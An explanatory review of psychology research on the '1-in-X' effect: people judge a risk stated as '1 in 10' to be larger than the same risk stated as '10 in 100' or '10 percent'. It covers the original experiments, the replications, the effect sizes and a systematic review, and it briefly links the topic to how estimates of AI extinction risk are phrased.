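# The 1-in-X effect: how "1 in 10" and "10 percent" change the way people judge the risk of catastrophe

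## Ways of writing the same chance, and how their effects are measured

"10 percent", "1 in 10", "2 in 20" and "10 in 100" all express the same chance. The 1-in-X effect is the tendency to judge that chance as larger when it is written as "1 in 10" than when it is written in one of the other forms. The effect matters for published estimates of the risk that AI will cause human extinction, because the choice of format may change how alarming an estimate seems.

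Pighin, Savadori and colleagues named the effect in 2011, in *The 1-in-X Effect on the Subjective Assessment of Medical Probabilities*. Most research since then has also dealt with medical risks, partly because doctors use the format so much. Sirota, Juanchich and Bonnefon (2018), in *"1-in-X" bias*, cite earlier figures on this. Family physicians preferred ratios like "1 in 200" to ratios like "5 in 1,000" for telling patients about prenatal risks (80.4 percent against 3.8 percent). On the website of the UK's National Health Service, the two formats' shares were 45.7 and 13.7 percent.

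### The formats and the arithmetic between them

In the 1-in-X format, the first number is always 1 and only the second number, X, changes, as in "1 in 10" and "1 in 200". The N-in-NX format multiplies both numbers by the same N. With an N of 5, "1 in 20" becomes "5 in 100". Pighin, Bogani and colleagues (2023) gave participants this pair in *The effect of the 1-in-X numerical format on choices*. Researchers often choose N so that the second number is 100 or 1,000, but other values also work. For example, "7 in 91" is an N-in-NX version of "1 in 13".

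Dividing 100 by X converts a 1-in-X ratio into a percentage, so 1 in 13 is 7.69 percent and 1 in 83 is 1.2 percent. Dividing 100 by the percentage gives X again, so 4 percent is 1 in 25. Often X is not a whole number. For 15 percent it is 6.67, so a writer who wants a whole number must choose 1 in 7 (14.3 percent) or 1 in 6 (16.7 percent).

For small risks this rounding hardly matters, and for large ones it matters a great deal. The distance between 1 in X and the next smaller chance, 1 in X+1, is 1 divided by X times X+1, which shrinks fast as X grows:

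| 1-in-X format | Percentage | Distance to the next smaller chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 | 100 | 50 percentage points |
| 1 in 2 | 50 | 16.7 points |
| 1 in 3 | 33.3 | 8.3 points |
| 1 in 10 | 10 | 0.9 points |
| 1 in 200 | 0.5 | 0.0025 points |

With whole numbers, the 1-in-X format has nothing between 1 in 3 (33 percent) and 1 in 2 (50 percent), and nothing between 50 percent and certainty. A forecaster who puts a risk at 40 percent can write "2 in 5" or "40 in 100", but the only 1-in-X equivalent is the awkward "1 in 2.5". Chances of 60, 75 or 90 percent have the same problem. An experiment that compares ordinary 1-in-X ratios with another format can therefore only use chances of 50 percent or less, and its results don't directly show how people read higher estimates.

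The 1-in-X format is also awkward because a larger X means a smaller risk, so 1 in 200 is a quarter of the risk of 1 in 50. With percentages, or ratios that share a second number, the bigger figure is the bigger risk, and adding is easy too. If two mutually exclusive outcomes have chances of 10 and 5 percent, the chance of one or the other is 15 percent. Someone starting from "1 in 10" and "1 in 20" has to find a common denominator to get 3 in 20, which can't be written as 1 in X with a whole number. *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1*, by Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, reviewed the experiments on tasks of this kind. It found mostly weak evidence, but strong evidence that people compute differences between chances more easily from rates such as "N in 100" than from 1-in-X ratios. This finding is about arithmetic, and would hold even if a single "1 in 10"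 made exactly the same impression as "10 percent".

None of these formats specifies the group or period that a chance refers to. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for designers of medical decision aids, advises against saying only that the chance of developing diabetes is 10 percent, because this leaves out the group of people concerned. It recommends a wording that gives both the group and the period: every year, 10 in 100 people with pre-diabetes develop diabetes. The guide also accepts "10%" in that sentence, so the missing information is a separate problem from the format. An experiment that compared "1 in 10 people each year" with a plain "10 percent" would confound the effect of the format with the effect of the added information.

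### The standard experiment

In principle, the format should not affect anyone's decision. *Graphical Depiction of Statistical Information Improves Gambling-Related Judgments* makes this point about a gamble with a 40 percent chance of success and one that succeeds four times in ten. Psychologists mostly use the same simple experiment to test whether the format does affect decisions.

Each participant reads a short scenario. In one used in several studies, the participant has booked a trip to Kenya and learns the risk of catching malaria there. The researchers randomly assign people to one of two versions, which differ only in whether they give the risk in the 1-in-X format or the N-in-NX format. Everyone then answers the same question, such as how probable it is that they will catch malaria on the trip, on a seven-point scale from "extremely low" to "extremely high". This rating is the participant's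 perceived probability, meaning how large the chance seems. The researchers then compare the two groups' average ratings.

Random assignment spreads people who worry more about malaria, and people who are better with fractions, across both groups. If the groups' averages still differ by more than chance would readily produce, the wording is the likely cause.

A verbal scale, which runs from "extremely low" to "extremely high", has no right answer, so nobody can be mistaken in rating a 0.5 percent risk of malaria as a 4 out of 7. When the two groups differ, a verbal scale cannot show whether "1 in 200" makes the risk seem too big or "5 in 1,000" makes it seem too small. A numerical scale can, because it has a correct response. In their 2018 experiments, Sirota and colleagues had some participants use a slider from 0 to 100, where the correct response to "1 in 13" is about 8, and others use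 a slider from 0 to 286, where it is 22.

A numerical scale may lead people to calculate an answer, for example by dividing 100 by 13, instead of giving their impression. To limit this, Sirota and colleagues asked for intuitions and chose ratios that are hard to convert in one's head. In two of the experiments, they showed the slider only on the next screen, after the ratio had disappeared. They also asked participants whether they had calculated, so that they could account for it in the analysis. Even so, a numerical scale probably constrains people more than a conversation about risk would, and a verbal scale is closer to the way most people register a number they read in passing. The two scales measure somewhat different things, and the size of the effect depends on which one a study uses.

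Some experiments add an icon array, a grid of circles or small figures that each stand for one person, with the people affected shown in colour. The grid for "1 in 10" has ten symbols, one of them coloured, and the grid for "10 in 100" has a hundred, ten of them coloured. Because readers can see the proportion without calculating it, researchers use icon arrays to test whether two wordings still lead to different judgements when the proportion is visible.

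### Seeing one format or both

In the standard experiment, each person sees only one format, which psychologists call separate evaluation. In joint evaluation, each person sees both and compares them. The distinction comes from research on choices in general, and switching from one method to the other can reverse a result.

*Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) describes an experiment in which people said what salary they would pay a computer programmer. One candidate had written 70 programs in the language the job required and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5. The other had written 10 programs and had an average of 4.9. People who saw both candidates offered more to the experienced one, $33,200 against $31,200. Among people who saw only one candidate, the order flipped, with $32,700 for the one with high grades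 and $26,800 for the experienced one. Hsee and colleagues propose that this happened because some facts are hard to judge alone. Few people know whether 70 programs is a lot until they can compare it with 10, whereas a grade of 4.9 out of 5 is plainly good.

A stated risk is often hard to judge on its own. Most people have no sense of whether a 0.5 percent chance of catching a disease is high, because they have nothing to compare it with, so the wording can sway them. When "1 in 10" and "10 in 100" appear side by side, some readers notice that the two are equal. Others show the opposite of the 1-in-X effect and judge 10 in 100 to be more likely, a tendency called ratio bias.

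Pighin and colleagues chose separate evaluation in 2011, with each person rating only one format, for two reasons. First, it is closer to what patients experience, since a doctor is unlikely to tell a patient that one treatment has a 1-in-10 chance of working and another a 10-in-100 chance. Second, people who see both formats start looking for a consistent way to answer, which hides their first impression. Pighin and colleagues accepted that the effect might not appear if the same person rated both.

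They also acknowledged a criticism of the design that goes back to the psychologist Michael Birnbaum. In 1999 he reported that when one group rated how large the number 9 is and another group rated 221, the 9 got the higher average rating. Presumably people compare 9 with other single digits and 221 with other numbers in the hundreds. Similarly, if "1 in 10" and "10 in 100" bring different comparisons to mind, the two groups may use the seven-point scale differently, and the gap between their ratings would then overstate any difference in how dangerous they think the risk is. Numerical sliders are less open to this objection because 8 out of 100 means the same to everybody, which is one reason to take results on numerical scales seriously even where the effects are smaller.

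### How large an effect is

A difference of half a point between two groups' average ratings on a seven-point scale may be large or small, depending on how much ratings vary within each group. Researchers usually measure this variation with the standard deviation, which is roughly how far a typical rating lies from the average. They divide the difference between the averages by the groups' standard deviation to get an effect size, Cohen's d, which they can compare across studies that use different scales.

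Cohen's d tends to come out too large when samples are small, which is why *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* recommends a corrected version, Hedges' g. *Current Research and Statistical Practices in Sport Science* gives the correction, where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people in the two groups:

g = d × (1 − 3 / (4(n₁ + n₂) − 9))

Suppose the "1 in 10" group averages 4.5, the "10 in 100" group averages 4.0, and the standard deviation is 1.2. Then d is 0.5 divided by 1.2, or 0.417. The correction gives a g of 0.413 with 50 people in each group and 0.40 with 10 in each.

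Two values of g come up repeatedly in research on the 1-in-X effect. Sirota, Juanchich and colleagues (2014), in *Decisive Evidence on a Smaller-Than-You-Think Phenomenon*, combined the early experiments and got 0.42. The 2018 experiments with numerical scales gave a combined value of 0.19. A formula that Ventura-León (2018) lists converts g into the percentage of one group whose ratings are lower than the other group's average, assuming that the ratings in both groups follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with the same spread. At g = 0.42, the average member of the 1-in-X group gives a higher rating than about 66 percent of the other group. At g = 0.19 the figure is about 58 percent, and with no effect it would be 50.

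By another of Ventura-León's formulas, if one person is picked at random from each group, the one who read the 1-in-X version gives the higher rating about 62 percent of the time when g = 0.42 and about 55 percent when g = 0.19. These figures are rough because the formula assumes a bell curve, which ratings on a seven-point scale can only approximate. An effect of this size is easy to miss in any one reader but could still shift the average impression of a large audience.

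Any such estimate comes from a limited sample, and another sample would have given a slightly different number. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. If researchers repeated a study many times and computed a 95 percent confidence interval each time, about 95 percent of those intervals would contain the true value. The interval runs from 0.29 to 0.54 for the 0.42 estimate, and from 0.05 to 0.32 for the 0.19 estimate. Neither interval includes zero, which is what researchers usually mean by "statistically significant", but the lower end of the second is close to no effect. Halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many participants.

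Both figures come from a meta-analysis, which combines the results of several studies into one estimate and gives more weight to the more precise studies. The 2014 meta-analysis covered 11 comparisons with a total of 1,131 people. Pooling helps because an experiment with too few participants can easily miss a modest effect, and several such experiments together can look like evidence that there is no effect. Pooling does not remove weaknesses that the experiments share, such as the use of imaginary trips and patients in nearly all the early ones.

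## The first experiments: "1 in 200" against "5 in 1,000"

Before 2011, findings on ratio formats conflicted. Studies of ratio bias had found that many people preferred a 10-in-100 chance of winning a lottery to a 1-in-10 chance. A common explanation was denominator neglect, which means giving too little weight to the second number of a ratio. If so, "5 in 1,000" should seem a bigger risk than "1 in 200", because 5 is more than 1. But in 1998 Yamaguchi, who studied how people in Japan judge risks they share with others, reported the reverse. People rated a threat as more probable when it would affect 1 person in 10 than when it would affect 10 in 100, as if they were neglecting the first number instead.

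Pighin and colleagues wanted to know which prediction held for patients who see only one format. Their paper in *Medical Decision Making* reports seven experiments with 669 participants in total, all unpaid volunteers who each filled in a single questionnaire in Italian.

### Malaria on a trip to Kenya

The 63 participants in experiment 1 were patients in the maternity ward of an Italian hospital. They read the scenario about a trip to Kenya, with the risk of malaria given as either "1 in 200" or "5 in 1,000". They then rated how likely they would be to catch malaria, how severe the disease is, and how worried they would be about the risk.

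On the seven-point scale, perceived probability averaged 3.8 with "1 in 200" and 3.1 with "5 in 1,000". If the format made no difference, a gap at least this large would turn up in about 1 percent of such experiments (p = 0.01). Worry, also on a seven-point scale, averaged 5.2 with "1 in 200" and 4.2 with "5 in 1,000". The gaps are about 0.6 standard deviations for perceived probability and 0.7 for worry. Denominator neglect would make "5 in 1,000" seem riskier, so it can't explain the result.

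People rated malaria as about equally severe in both formats, with averages of 3.6 and 3.5 on a five-point scale. If "1 in 200" had simply put them in a more anxious mood, they might have rated the disease itself as worse.

Pighin and colleagues then asked whether the format raised worry by raising perceived probability. They used path analysis, a series of regressions, to split the link between format and worry into a direct part and a part that runs through perceived probability. The coefficients are standardized, so 0 means no association and, with a single predictor, 1 means a perfect one.

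On its own, the format predicted worry with a coefficient of 0.33 and perceived probability with one of 0.31. Perceived probability predicted worry with a coefficient of 0.61. In a regression that used both the format and perceived probability to predict worry, perceived probability had a coefficient of 0.57, while the format's fell to 0.15 and was no longer significant. The format's indirect effect on worry, through perceived probability, was 0.31 times 0.57, or 0.18, and the remaining 0.15 was direct. Slightly more than half of the effect was therefore indirect, and a further test found this indirect part significantly different from zero (p = 0.02).

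They concluded that the women worried more because the risk seemed more probable. The data fit the reverse explanation about as well, in which "1 in 200" first makes people worry and worried people then rate the risk as more probable. Calculating this version from the published coefficients shows that adding worry to the regression lowers the format's coefficient for perceived probability from 0.31 to about 0.12. Random assignment shows that the format changed both ratings, but not which one changed first. To find out, researchers would have to change perceived probability by some other means and see whether worry follows. The worry question also repeated the ratio, so the format could have affected worry directly at that point too.

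In the other six experiments they measured only perceived probability, so the paper's evidence about worry comes from these 63 women alone.

### Counting digits and comparing second numbers

The researchers recruited employees of local offices and companies for the four parts of experiment 2. The first part tested whether the result would hold for another disease and for people who were not maternity patients. The other three tested rival explanations.

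| Experiment | Participants | Risk | Formats | Average ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2a | 80 | Hepatitis A on a trip to Kenya | 1 in 200; 5 in 1,000 | 3.9; 2.9 (7-point scale) |
| 2b | 100 | Down syndrome, mother aged 48 | 1 in 12; 10 in 120 | 7.5; 6.2 (11-point scale) |
| 2c | 66 | Down syndrome, mother aged 45 | 3 in 48; 10 in 160 | 3.9; 3.7 (7-point scale) |
| 2d | 87 | Domestic violence against women in Peru | 2 in 5; 40 in 100 | 5.0; 4.9 (7-point scale) |

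Experiment 2a produced the largest effect in the paper, about 0.9 standard deviations.

Experiment 2b tested whether the number of digits could explain the result. Both "1 in 200" and "5 in 1,000" start with a single digit, so people might judge "5 in 1,000" to be smaller just because its second number has four digits instead of three. In "10 in 120", both numbers have one more digit than in "1 in 12", so someone who compares digit counts should judge "10 in 120" to be larger. Participants still gave higher ratings to "1 in 12" (p = 0.02).

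The paper gives both groups in this experiment a standard deviation of 0.4, which looks wrong. The test statistic t is the gap between two averages divided by the gap's standard error, which measures how much the gap would vary from sample to sample. With standard deviations of 0.4, a gap of 1.3 points would give a t of about 16, but the paper reports 2.4. The 0.4 is probably the standard error of each average. If so, the standard deviation is about 2.8 and the effect size is a little under 0.5, whereas the printed figure would give an effect size above 3.

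The 1-in-X version of a ratio always has a smaller second number than the N-in-NX version, so people might be responding to that smaller number rather than to the 1. Yamaguchi's finding suggests this, since a threat might seem more remote when more people share it. Experiments 2c and 2d therefore compared equal ratios with different second numbers, without using 1 as the first number. If a small second number makes a risk seem larger, "3 in 48" should seem riskier than "10 in 160", and "2 in 5" riskier than "40 in 100". In both cases the ratings were nearly the same (p = 0.63 and p = 0.77), and the researchers concluded that the effect is specific to the 1-in-X format.

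This conclusion relies on two null results from small samples. The 95 percent confidence interval for the gap between the formats runs from about -0.7 to +1.1 points in experiment 2c and from about -0.5 to +0.7 in 2d. Both intervals include the 0.7-point gap from experiment 1. If the true effect for these pairs were 0.42 standard deviations, as the 2014 meta-analysis estimated, experiment 2c would have had about a 40 percent chance of detecting it and 2d about a 50 percent chance. There would have been about a 30 percent chance that both experiments missed it.

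Pooling the two results gives an effect of about 0.09 standard deviations, with an interval from roughly -0.2 to 0.4. The paper's five comparisons of a 1-in-X ratio with an N-in-NX ratio, leaving out the one with a picture, average about 0.6. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but the experiments also used different risks and different people. A cleaner test would randomly assign people to "1 in 16", "3 in 48" or "10 in 160", which all equal 6.25 percent.

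Other research gives the conclusion some support. *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* (Ancker, Benda and colleagues, 2025) reviews experiments on how people judge a single health risk and grades each finding's credibility. It lists five reasonably credible findings on ratios with different first and second numbers. Four of them, including experiments 2c and 2d, showed no difference in perceived probability, although some other studies in the review had mixed results. In *Understanding the 1-in-X format effect in risk communication* (Savadori and Pighin, 2025), participants found "1 in 50" easier to picture than "20 in 1,000", but did not find "3 in 50" easier to picture than "60 in 1,000". This supports a special role for the 1 only indirectly, because the experiment measured ease of picturing and not perceived probability.

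### A jar of balls and an icon array

The last two experiments tested ways to remove the effect. In experiment 3, another 81 maternity patients read the malaria scenario with an added analogy, which was to imagine drawing a ball from a jar where a red ball meant catching malaria. For "1 in 200" the jar held 1 red ball and 199 white ones, and for "5 in 1,000" it held 5 red and 995 white. Perceived probability averaged 3.7 for "1 in 200" and 3.1 for "5 in 1,000" (p = 0.02), almost the same as in experiment 1.

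So the analogy did not remove the effect. It is less clear whether the analogy weakened it, because experiment 3 had no group without the jar, and the only comparison is with the earlier sample. The analogy was also of limited help because it kept the difference it was supposed to overcome. People who read "1 in 200" pictured one red ball, and people who read "5 in 1,000" pictured five.

Experiment 4 had 192 participants and four groups. Everyone read about a pregnant 45-year-old woman whose chance of having a child with Down syndrome was "1 in 10" or "10 in 100". Half of the participants also saw a matching icon array. They gave their ratings on an 11-point scale:

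| | 1 in 10 | 10 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Without icon array | 7.4 | 5.6 |
| With icon array | 5.9 | 6.0 |

Without the picture, the 1-in-X effect appeared as usual (p = 0.02). With it, the ratings were practically equal (p = 0.97).

These two p-values alone don't show that the picture removed the effect, because one significant result and one non-significant result can differ by chance. The claim needs a test of the interaction, which directly checks whether the gap between formats was smaller with the picture than without it. Pighin and colleagues ran this test and reported a significant result, but the test was one-tailed. A one-tailed test counts only a difference in the direction the researchers expect, which halves the p-value compared with a two-tailed test, which counts a difference in either direction. The researchers had a reason to expect a smaller gap with the picture, since earlier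 studies had suggested that icon arrays help people weigh both numbers of a ratio. But the other tests in the paper are two-tailed, and by that standard the p-value is about 0.10, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

The averages without the picture also don't match the paper's other statistics. With the reported standard deviations, the 1.8-point gap between them implies a t of about 3.1, but the paper reports 2.4. A gap of about 1.4 points would fit both the reported t and the reported interaction, so one of the two averages may be a misprint.

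Later work fits the pattern in experiment 4, where the picture mostly lowered the ratings for "1 in 10" and barely changed those for "10 in 100". In nearly all the findings that Ancker and colleagues reviewed, adding an icon array to a ratio like "4 in 100" changed neither perceived probability nor worry. In two other findings, adding one to a 1-in-X ratio lowered perceived probability, but only under certain conditions. But when Pighin and colleagues showed people a picture of all the tickets in a real-money lottery in 2023, the format still affected their choices.

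### Small samples, and 56 doctors

All five comparisons of a 1-in-X ratio with an N-in-NX ratio, without a picture, were significant. This is strong evidence that the format had an effect, but it is also slightly suspicious for experiments of 63 to 100 people. If the true effect were 0.42 standard deviations, each experiment would have had about a 40 to 55 percent chance of a significant result, and all five would have been significant only about 2 percent of the time. If the true effect were 0.6, all five would have been significant about a quarter of the time. The researchers may have been lucky, their scenarios may have suited the effect unusually well, or weaker results may have gone unpublished. The effect is probably real but smaller than these experiments suggest, and replications by other teams also point that way.

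The paper has much less evidence about experts. Pighin and colleagues suspected that doctors, who use such ratios every day, might no longer notice a difference between the formats and so might not realise that their patients do. They repeated experiment 1 with 56 doctors at an Italian hospital and reported the result in a footnote. The doctors' average perceived probability was 4.5 for both formats.

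With so few doctors, the 95 percent confidence interval for their gap was wide, running from -0.7 to +0.7 points. The result is therefore compatible with no effect, with an effect as large as the patients' in experiment 1 (0.7 points), and with an equally large one in the opposite direction. A direct comparison of the two gaps doesn't show a reliable difference either (p is about 0.12), so this sample doesn't prove that professional experience protects people from the effect. The doctors also rated the risk higher than either group of patients had, perhaps because they used the verbal scale differently.

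### Which format misleads

Because these experiments used verbal scales, they can't show which format misleads. Pighin and colleagues acknowledged this, so they hesitated to tell doctors which format to use. They suggested that a doctor should ideally use the same format throughout with each patient, so that the patient can compare risks fairly, though they noted that the next doctor might use another. They also thought that when a patient's preferences are unclear, a doctor could deliberately choose the format more likely to steer the patient towards a decision that is good for them.

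They did offer one tentative argument against the 1-in-X format. In experiment 4, ratings with an icon array were close to those for "10 in 100" without one, and well below those for "1 in 10". If icon arrays give people a more accurate impression, then "1 in 10" is the format that distorts. But the experiment didn't test that assumption, and there is some reason to doubt it. Ancker and colleagues found that people tend to perceive a risk as smaller when they see an icon array in place of a number, so icon arrays may also bias people's judgments.

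In the same issue of the journal, Zikmund-Fisher's *Time to Retire the 1-in-X Risk Format* (2011) called for an end to the format. Pighin and colleagues also cited earlier evidence that people understand risks less well when the first number is always 1 and the second keeps changing. That would be a reason to avoid "1 in 200" even if "5 in 1,000" turned out to be the misleading format.

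## Replications, pooled size and accuracy

The 1-in-X effect is probably smaller than the average of about 0.6 standard deviations found in the 2011 experiments. Between 2014 and 2019, the psychologist Miroslav Sirota and his co-authors published three more sets of experiments, with about 3,500 participants in all, which give a better estimate of its size. One set also tested whether the 1-in-X format makes people overestimate a risk.

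### Five replications, three of them not significant

In 2014, Sirota and colleagues ran five replications with samples they considered large enough to detect the effect. The difference between the formats was not significant in three of them. When the researchers combined these results with those from 2011, the pooled estimate across 11 comparisons and 1,131 participants was 0.42.

Three of the five replications did not detect the effect, which fits a smaller effect well. The five 2011 comparisons without a picture covered about 420 people. The pool apparently included a sixth comparison from that paper, presumably either the one with an icon array or the one with doctors, neither of which showed a difference. If so, the five replications, with roughly 120 to 130 people in each, must have averaged about 0.35 for the overall figure to be 0.42.

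If the true effect size is 0.35, an experiment of that kind has about a 50 percent chance of a significant result, so two significant results in five are unsurprising. If the true size were 0.6, each replication would have had about a 90 percent chance, and three or more of the five would fail to reach significance less than 1 percent of the time. If there were no effect, two or more of the five would be significant about 2 percent of the time.

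Sirota and colleagues also calculated a Bayes factor for the pooled data. An ordinary significance test can give evidence against the null hypothesis, which is that there is no effect, but not for it, because a non-significant result may just mean that the sample was too small. A Bayes factor is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under the other, so it can give evidence for the null hypothesis as well as against it (Etz and Vandekerckhove, 2016, *A Bayesian Perspective on the Reproducibility Project*).

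Multiplying the prior odds of a hypothesis by the Bayes factor gives the updated odds. *The Bayesian audit* applies this calculation to another disputed finding in psychology. A sceptic might give the 1-in-X effect a 20 percent chance of being real, which is odds of 1 to 4. A Bayes factor of 3 in favour of the effect would raise the odds to 3 to 4, or a 43 percent chance. A Bayes factor of 100 would raise them to 100 to 4, or 96 percent.

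Sirota and colleagues put the null hypothesis on top of the ratio instead, so their very low Bayes factor favours the effect. They called the evidence "decisive", which on the usual scale means a factor of more than 100 in the effect's favour. That should persuade even the sceptic in the example that the effect exists, but we can learn little from it about the effect's size. The calculation also assumes that the 11 comparisons are a fair sample of the experiments people have run.

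The effect did not vary reliably with age, gender, numeracy (skill with numbers) or cognitive reflection (the habit of checking an intuitive answer before giving it). So it doesn't seem to be confined to people who struggle with maths. Small differences between groups may have gone undetected, because detecting them takes far more participants than detecting the effect itself.

### Could publication bias explain it?

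Publication bias arises when significant results are published more often than null ones. The abstract of the 2014 paper doesn't mention a test for it. The usual tests look for small studies with unusually large effects, and they have little power with only 11 comparisons. It is some reassurance that the three non-significant replications were published, but a better check is a set of experiments from researchers who reported every one they ran.

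In *Ratio format shapes health decisions* (2019), Sirota and Juanchich reported three experiments with a total of 1,912 adults in the UK. They noted that published effects tend to be inflated, but argued that theirs should not be, because they had reported all of their experiments. Participants rated the risk on an 11-point verbal scale. The effect sizes below are calculated from the paper's test statistics.

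| Experiment | Participants | Risk | Formats | Average ratings | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 605 | Malaria on a trip to Kenya | 1 in 13; 10 in 130 | 6.3; 5.2 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 605 | Mental side effects of a steroid | 1 in 20; 5 in 100 | 5.1; 3.8 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 702 | Mental side effects of a steroid | 1 in 20; 10 in 200 | 5.2; 4.9 | 0.12 |

The pooled effect was 0.36, almost the same as the effect of about 0.35 in the 2014 replications. Publication bias is therefore unlikely to explain much of the 0.42, although it may well have inflated the 2011 results.

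Experiment 3 was not significant (p = 0.10). Sirota and Juanchich answered that mixed results are normal. If each of three experiments has an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect, exactly two will be significant 38.4 percent of the time, compared with 0.7 percent if there is no effect. This makes their mixed result about 55 times more likely if the effect is real.

That is a good argument that the effect exists, but it attributes the weak third result to chance. The effects in experiments 2 and 3 differ too much for that to be likely (p < 0.001), so something about the third experiment probably made the effect smaller. The paper's narrower confidence interval for the pooled effect, 0.24 to 0.47, therefore understates the uncertainty, because it assumes that all three experiments measured the same true value. The interval that allows the true value to vary between experiments is 0.11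 to 0.60.

At least three things had changed in Experiment 3. It used a different online panel, which roughly matched the UK's adult population in age, gender, education and area. It used "10 in 200" instead of "5 in 100". Participants also gave their rating two pages after the scenario, after deciding whether to take the drug. The average for "1 in 20" hardly changed between the two experiments, while the average for the other format rose from 3.8 to 4.9. Perhaps "10 in 200" seems bigger than "5 in 100", but the panel also changed, so there is no way to be sure. The sample closest to the general public showed the smallest effect, which is a little worrying.

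### The same risks on five answer scales

All the experiments so far used verbal scales. In 2018, Sirota and colleagues varied the scale. They recruited 1,003 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and excluded 28 who said at the end that the researchers should not use their answers. That left 975 people aged 18 to 74.

The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five answer scales and then to one of the two formats. Any difference in results between the scales is therefore very probably due to the scales themselves, whereas a difference between separate studies that use different scales could also be due to the people or the scenarios.

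Everyone read four scenarios about catching a disease on a trip abroad, in random order:

| Trip | Disease | Chance | 1-in-X | N-in-NX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | Malaria | 7.69% | 1 in 13 | 7 in 91 |
| Sierra Leone | Ebola | 1.20% | 1 in 83 | 2 in 166 |
| Norway | Flu | 14.29% | 1 in 7 | 10 in 70 |
| Slovakia | Lyme disease | 33.33% | 1 in 3 | 13 in 39 |

One group answered on an 11-point verbal scale. The other four used sliders, from 0 to 100 or from 0 to 286, which appeared either with the ratio or on the next screen. The ratings for "1 in X" were higher on average with all five scales:

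| Answer scale | Effect size | p |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal, 11 points | 0.63 | < 0.001 |
| Slider from 0 to 100 | 0.09 | 0.53 |
| Slider from 0 to 286 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Slider from 0 to 100, on the next screen | 0.35 | 0.016 |
| Slider from 0 to 286, on the next screen | 0.16 | 0.28 |

The figures for the separate sliders are calculated from the published test statistics. The combined effect for the four sliders was 0.19. The 95 percent confidence interval for the verbal scale was 0.35 to 0.91, and the effect differed significantly between the verbal scale and the sliders (p = 0.005).

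Only one slider gave a significant result by itself. With some 190 to 200 people in each slider group, an effect of 0.19 had only about a one-in-four chance of reaching significance, so this is about the result it would produce. The sample sizes were chosen to detect an effect of 0.42. The effects were somewhat larger when the slider appeared on the next screen, as expected if people then relied more on their first impression, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

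The paper also gives an average of 0.27 over all five scales, but this depends on how many scales of each kind the researchers happened to include. Four of the five were sliders, and the average would have been higher with more verbal groups. For a reader who wants one figure from the study, 0.63 is the better choice for verbal judgements and 0.19 for slider ratings.

The effect of the format did not differ reliably between the four scenarios, even though their chances ranged from about 1 to 33 percent.

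### Both formats lead to overestimates

To see which format misleads people, Sirota and colleagues converted the answers on the 0-to-286 slider into percentages, then subtracted the true chance from every slider answer. For example, an answer of 15 percent for "1 in 13" was 7.3 percentage points too high.

On average, people overestimated the risk by 6.0 points with the 1-in-X format and by 3.5 points with the N-in-NX format. The four true chances average about 14 percent, so the answers averaged about 20 percent in the 1-in-X group and just under 18 percent in the N-in-NX group. In a statistical model that allowed for differences between people and scenarios, the gap between the formats was 2.2 points (p = 0.014).

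Sirota and colleagues argued that the effect does not come from mistakes in converting the ratios, and their data support them. They reasoned that "1 in 7" is no harder to convert than "10 in 70", and that mistakes should be more common with the larger numbers, which would produce the opposite result. People who said they had calculated were no more accurate than the others, and the gap between the formats was about the same in both groups. Participants also rated the two formats equally difficult to place on the slider, at an average of 2.4 out of 5 for each. Neither measure is perfect, since people may not remember or admit doing arithmetic.

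A more serious problem is that when the true chance is 1.2 percent, an answer can be at most 1.2 points too low but almost 99 points too high. Careless or confused answers therefore push the average up in either format. There were probably quite a few such answers, because the standard deviations of the errors, 17.1 and 14.3 points, were several times the average errors. A minority of very high answers could account for much of the overestimation, even if the typical participant was roughly right.

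Careless people should be about equally common in the two format groups, so the finding that "1 in X" draws higher answers than "N in NX" is fairly safe. Their answers cast more doubt on the finding that people overestimate "7 in 91" at all. Medians would help settle this because a few extreme answers barely affect them, and anyone can calculate them from the public data.

Sirota and colleagues also tested whether some people are less likely to misjudge the risk. They measured health literacy with six questions about the nutrition label on a tub of ice cream, and numeracy by asking people to rate their own skill with numbers. People who scored higher on either measure overestimated less. Each extra point on the six-point numeracy scale went with an overestimate about 1.8 points lower. But neither measure reliably changed the gap between the formats, which agrees with the 2014 result for numeracy.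 The health-literacy result is weaker evidence because the average score was 5 out of 6, and few participants can have had low health literacy.

### The verdict of a systematic review

Ancker and colleagues reached a more confident conclusion in 2025. Their review is part of the Making Numbers Meaningful project, which searched seven databases and four journals for experiments, published up to 2020, on how to present health figures to the public. The part on how people react to a single probability contains 466 findings from 161 articles. One experiment can supply several findings, such as one about perceived probability and another about worry.

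A small panel of experts scored each finding's credibility from 1 to 10, considering the sample size, the statistics, the size of the effect, how fair the comparison was and the risk of bias. They set aside findings that scored 4 or less, then grouped the rest and graded each group as strong, moderate, weak or insufficient evidence. A group could be graded "strong" only if its findings were highly consistent and their credibility was high, or a mix of high and moderate.

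The review counted 22 findings that compared the 1-in-X format with other formats. Sixteen showed the effect and six did not, and the review graded the evidence as strong. That grade seems generous by the review's own rules, which rate a mix of null results and significant results in one direction as only "moderate" in consistency and allow it a grade of "moderate" at best. Still, the review reports no significant result in the opposite direction, and 16 significant findings would be very hard to explain if the effect did not exist.

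The three non-significant replications of 2014 account for four of the six null findings, because one of them measured both perceived probability and worry. The other two null findings come from experiments by Gurmankin and colleagues in 2004 and Knapp and colleagues in 2013. Two of the replications add to the limited evidence about worry. The "1 in X" format increased worry in one but not in the other.

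The 22 findings are not fully independent. Twelve come from the 2011 and 2014 papers, which the 2014 meta-analysis had already pooled, and two more come from later papers by members of the same teams. The remaining eight come from six papers by other researchers. Six of those eight findings show the effect, though some of these are not clean tests. In one paper, which supplied two of the findings, the effect appeared only at some levels of probability and in some emotional conditions. Another paper compared a range, such as "up to 1 in 100", with a single rate.

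The grade also reflects only confidence that there is an effect, not how large it is. The panel was not entirely neutral, since one of its two regular members, Zikmund-Fisher, had called in 2011 for an end to the format, although a third researcher replaced a member who had a conflict of interest.

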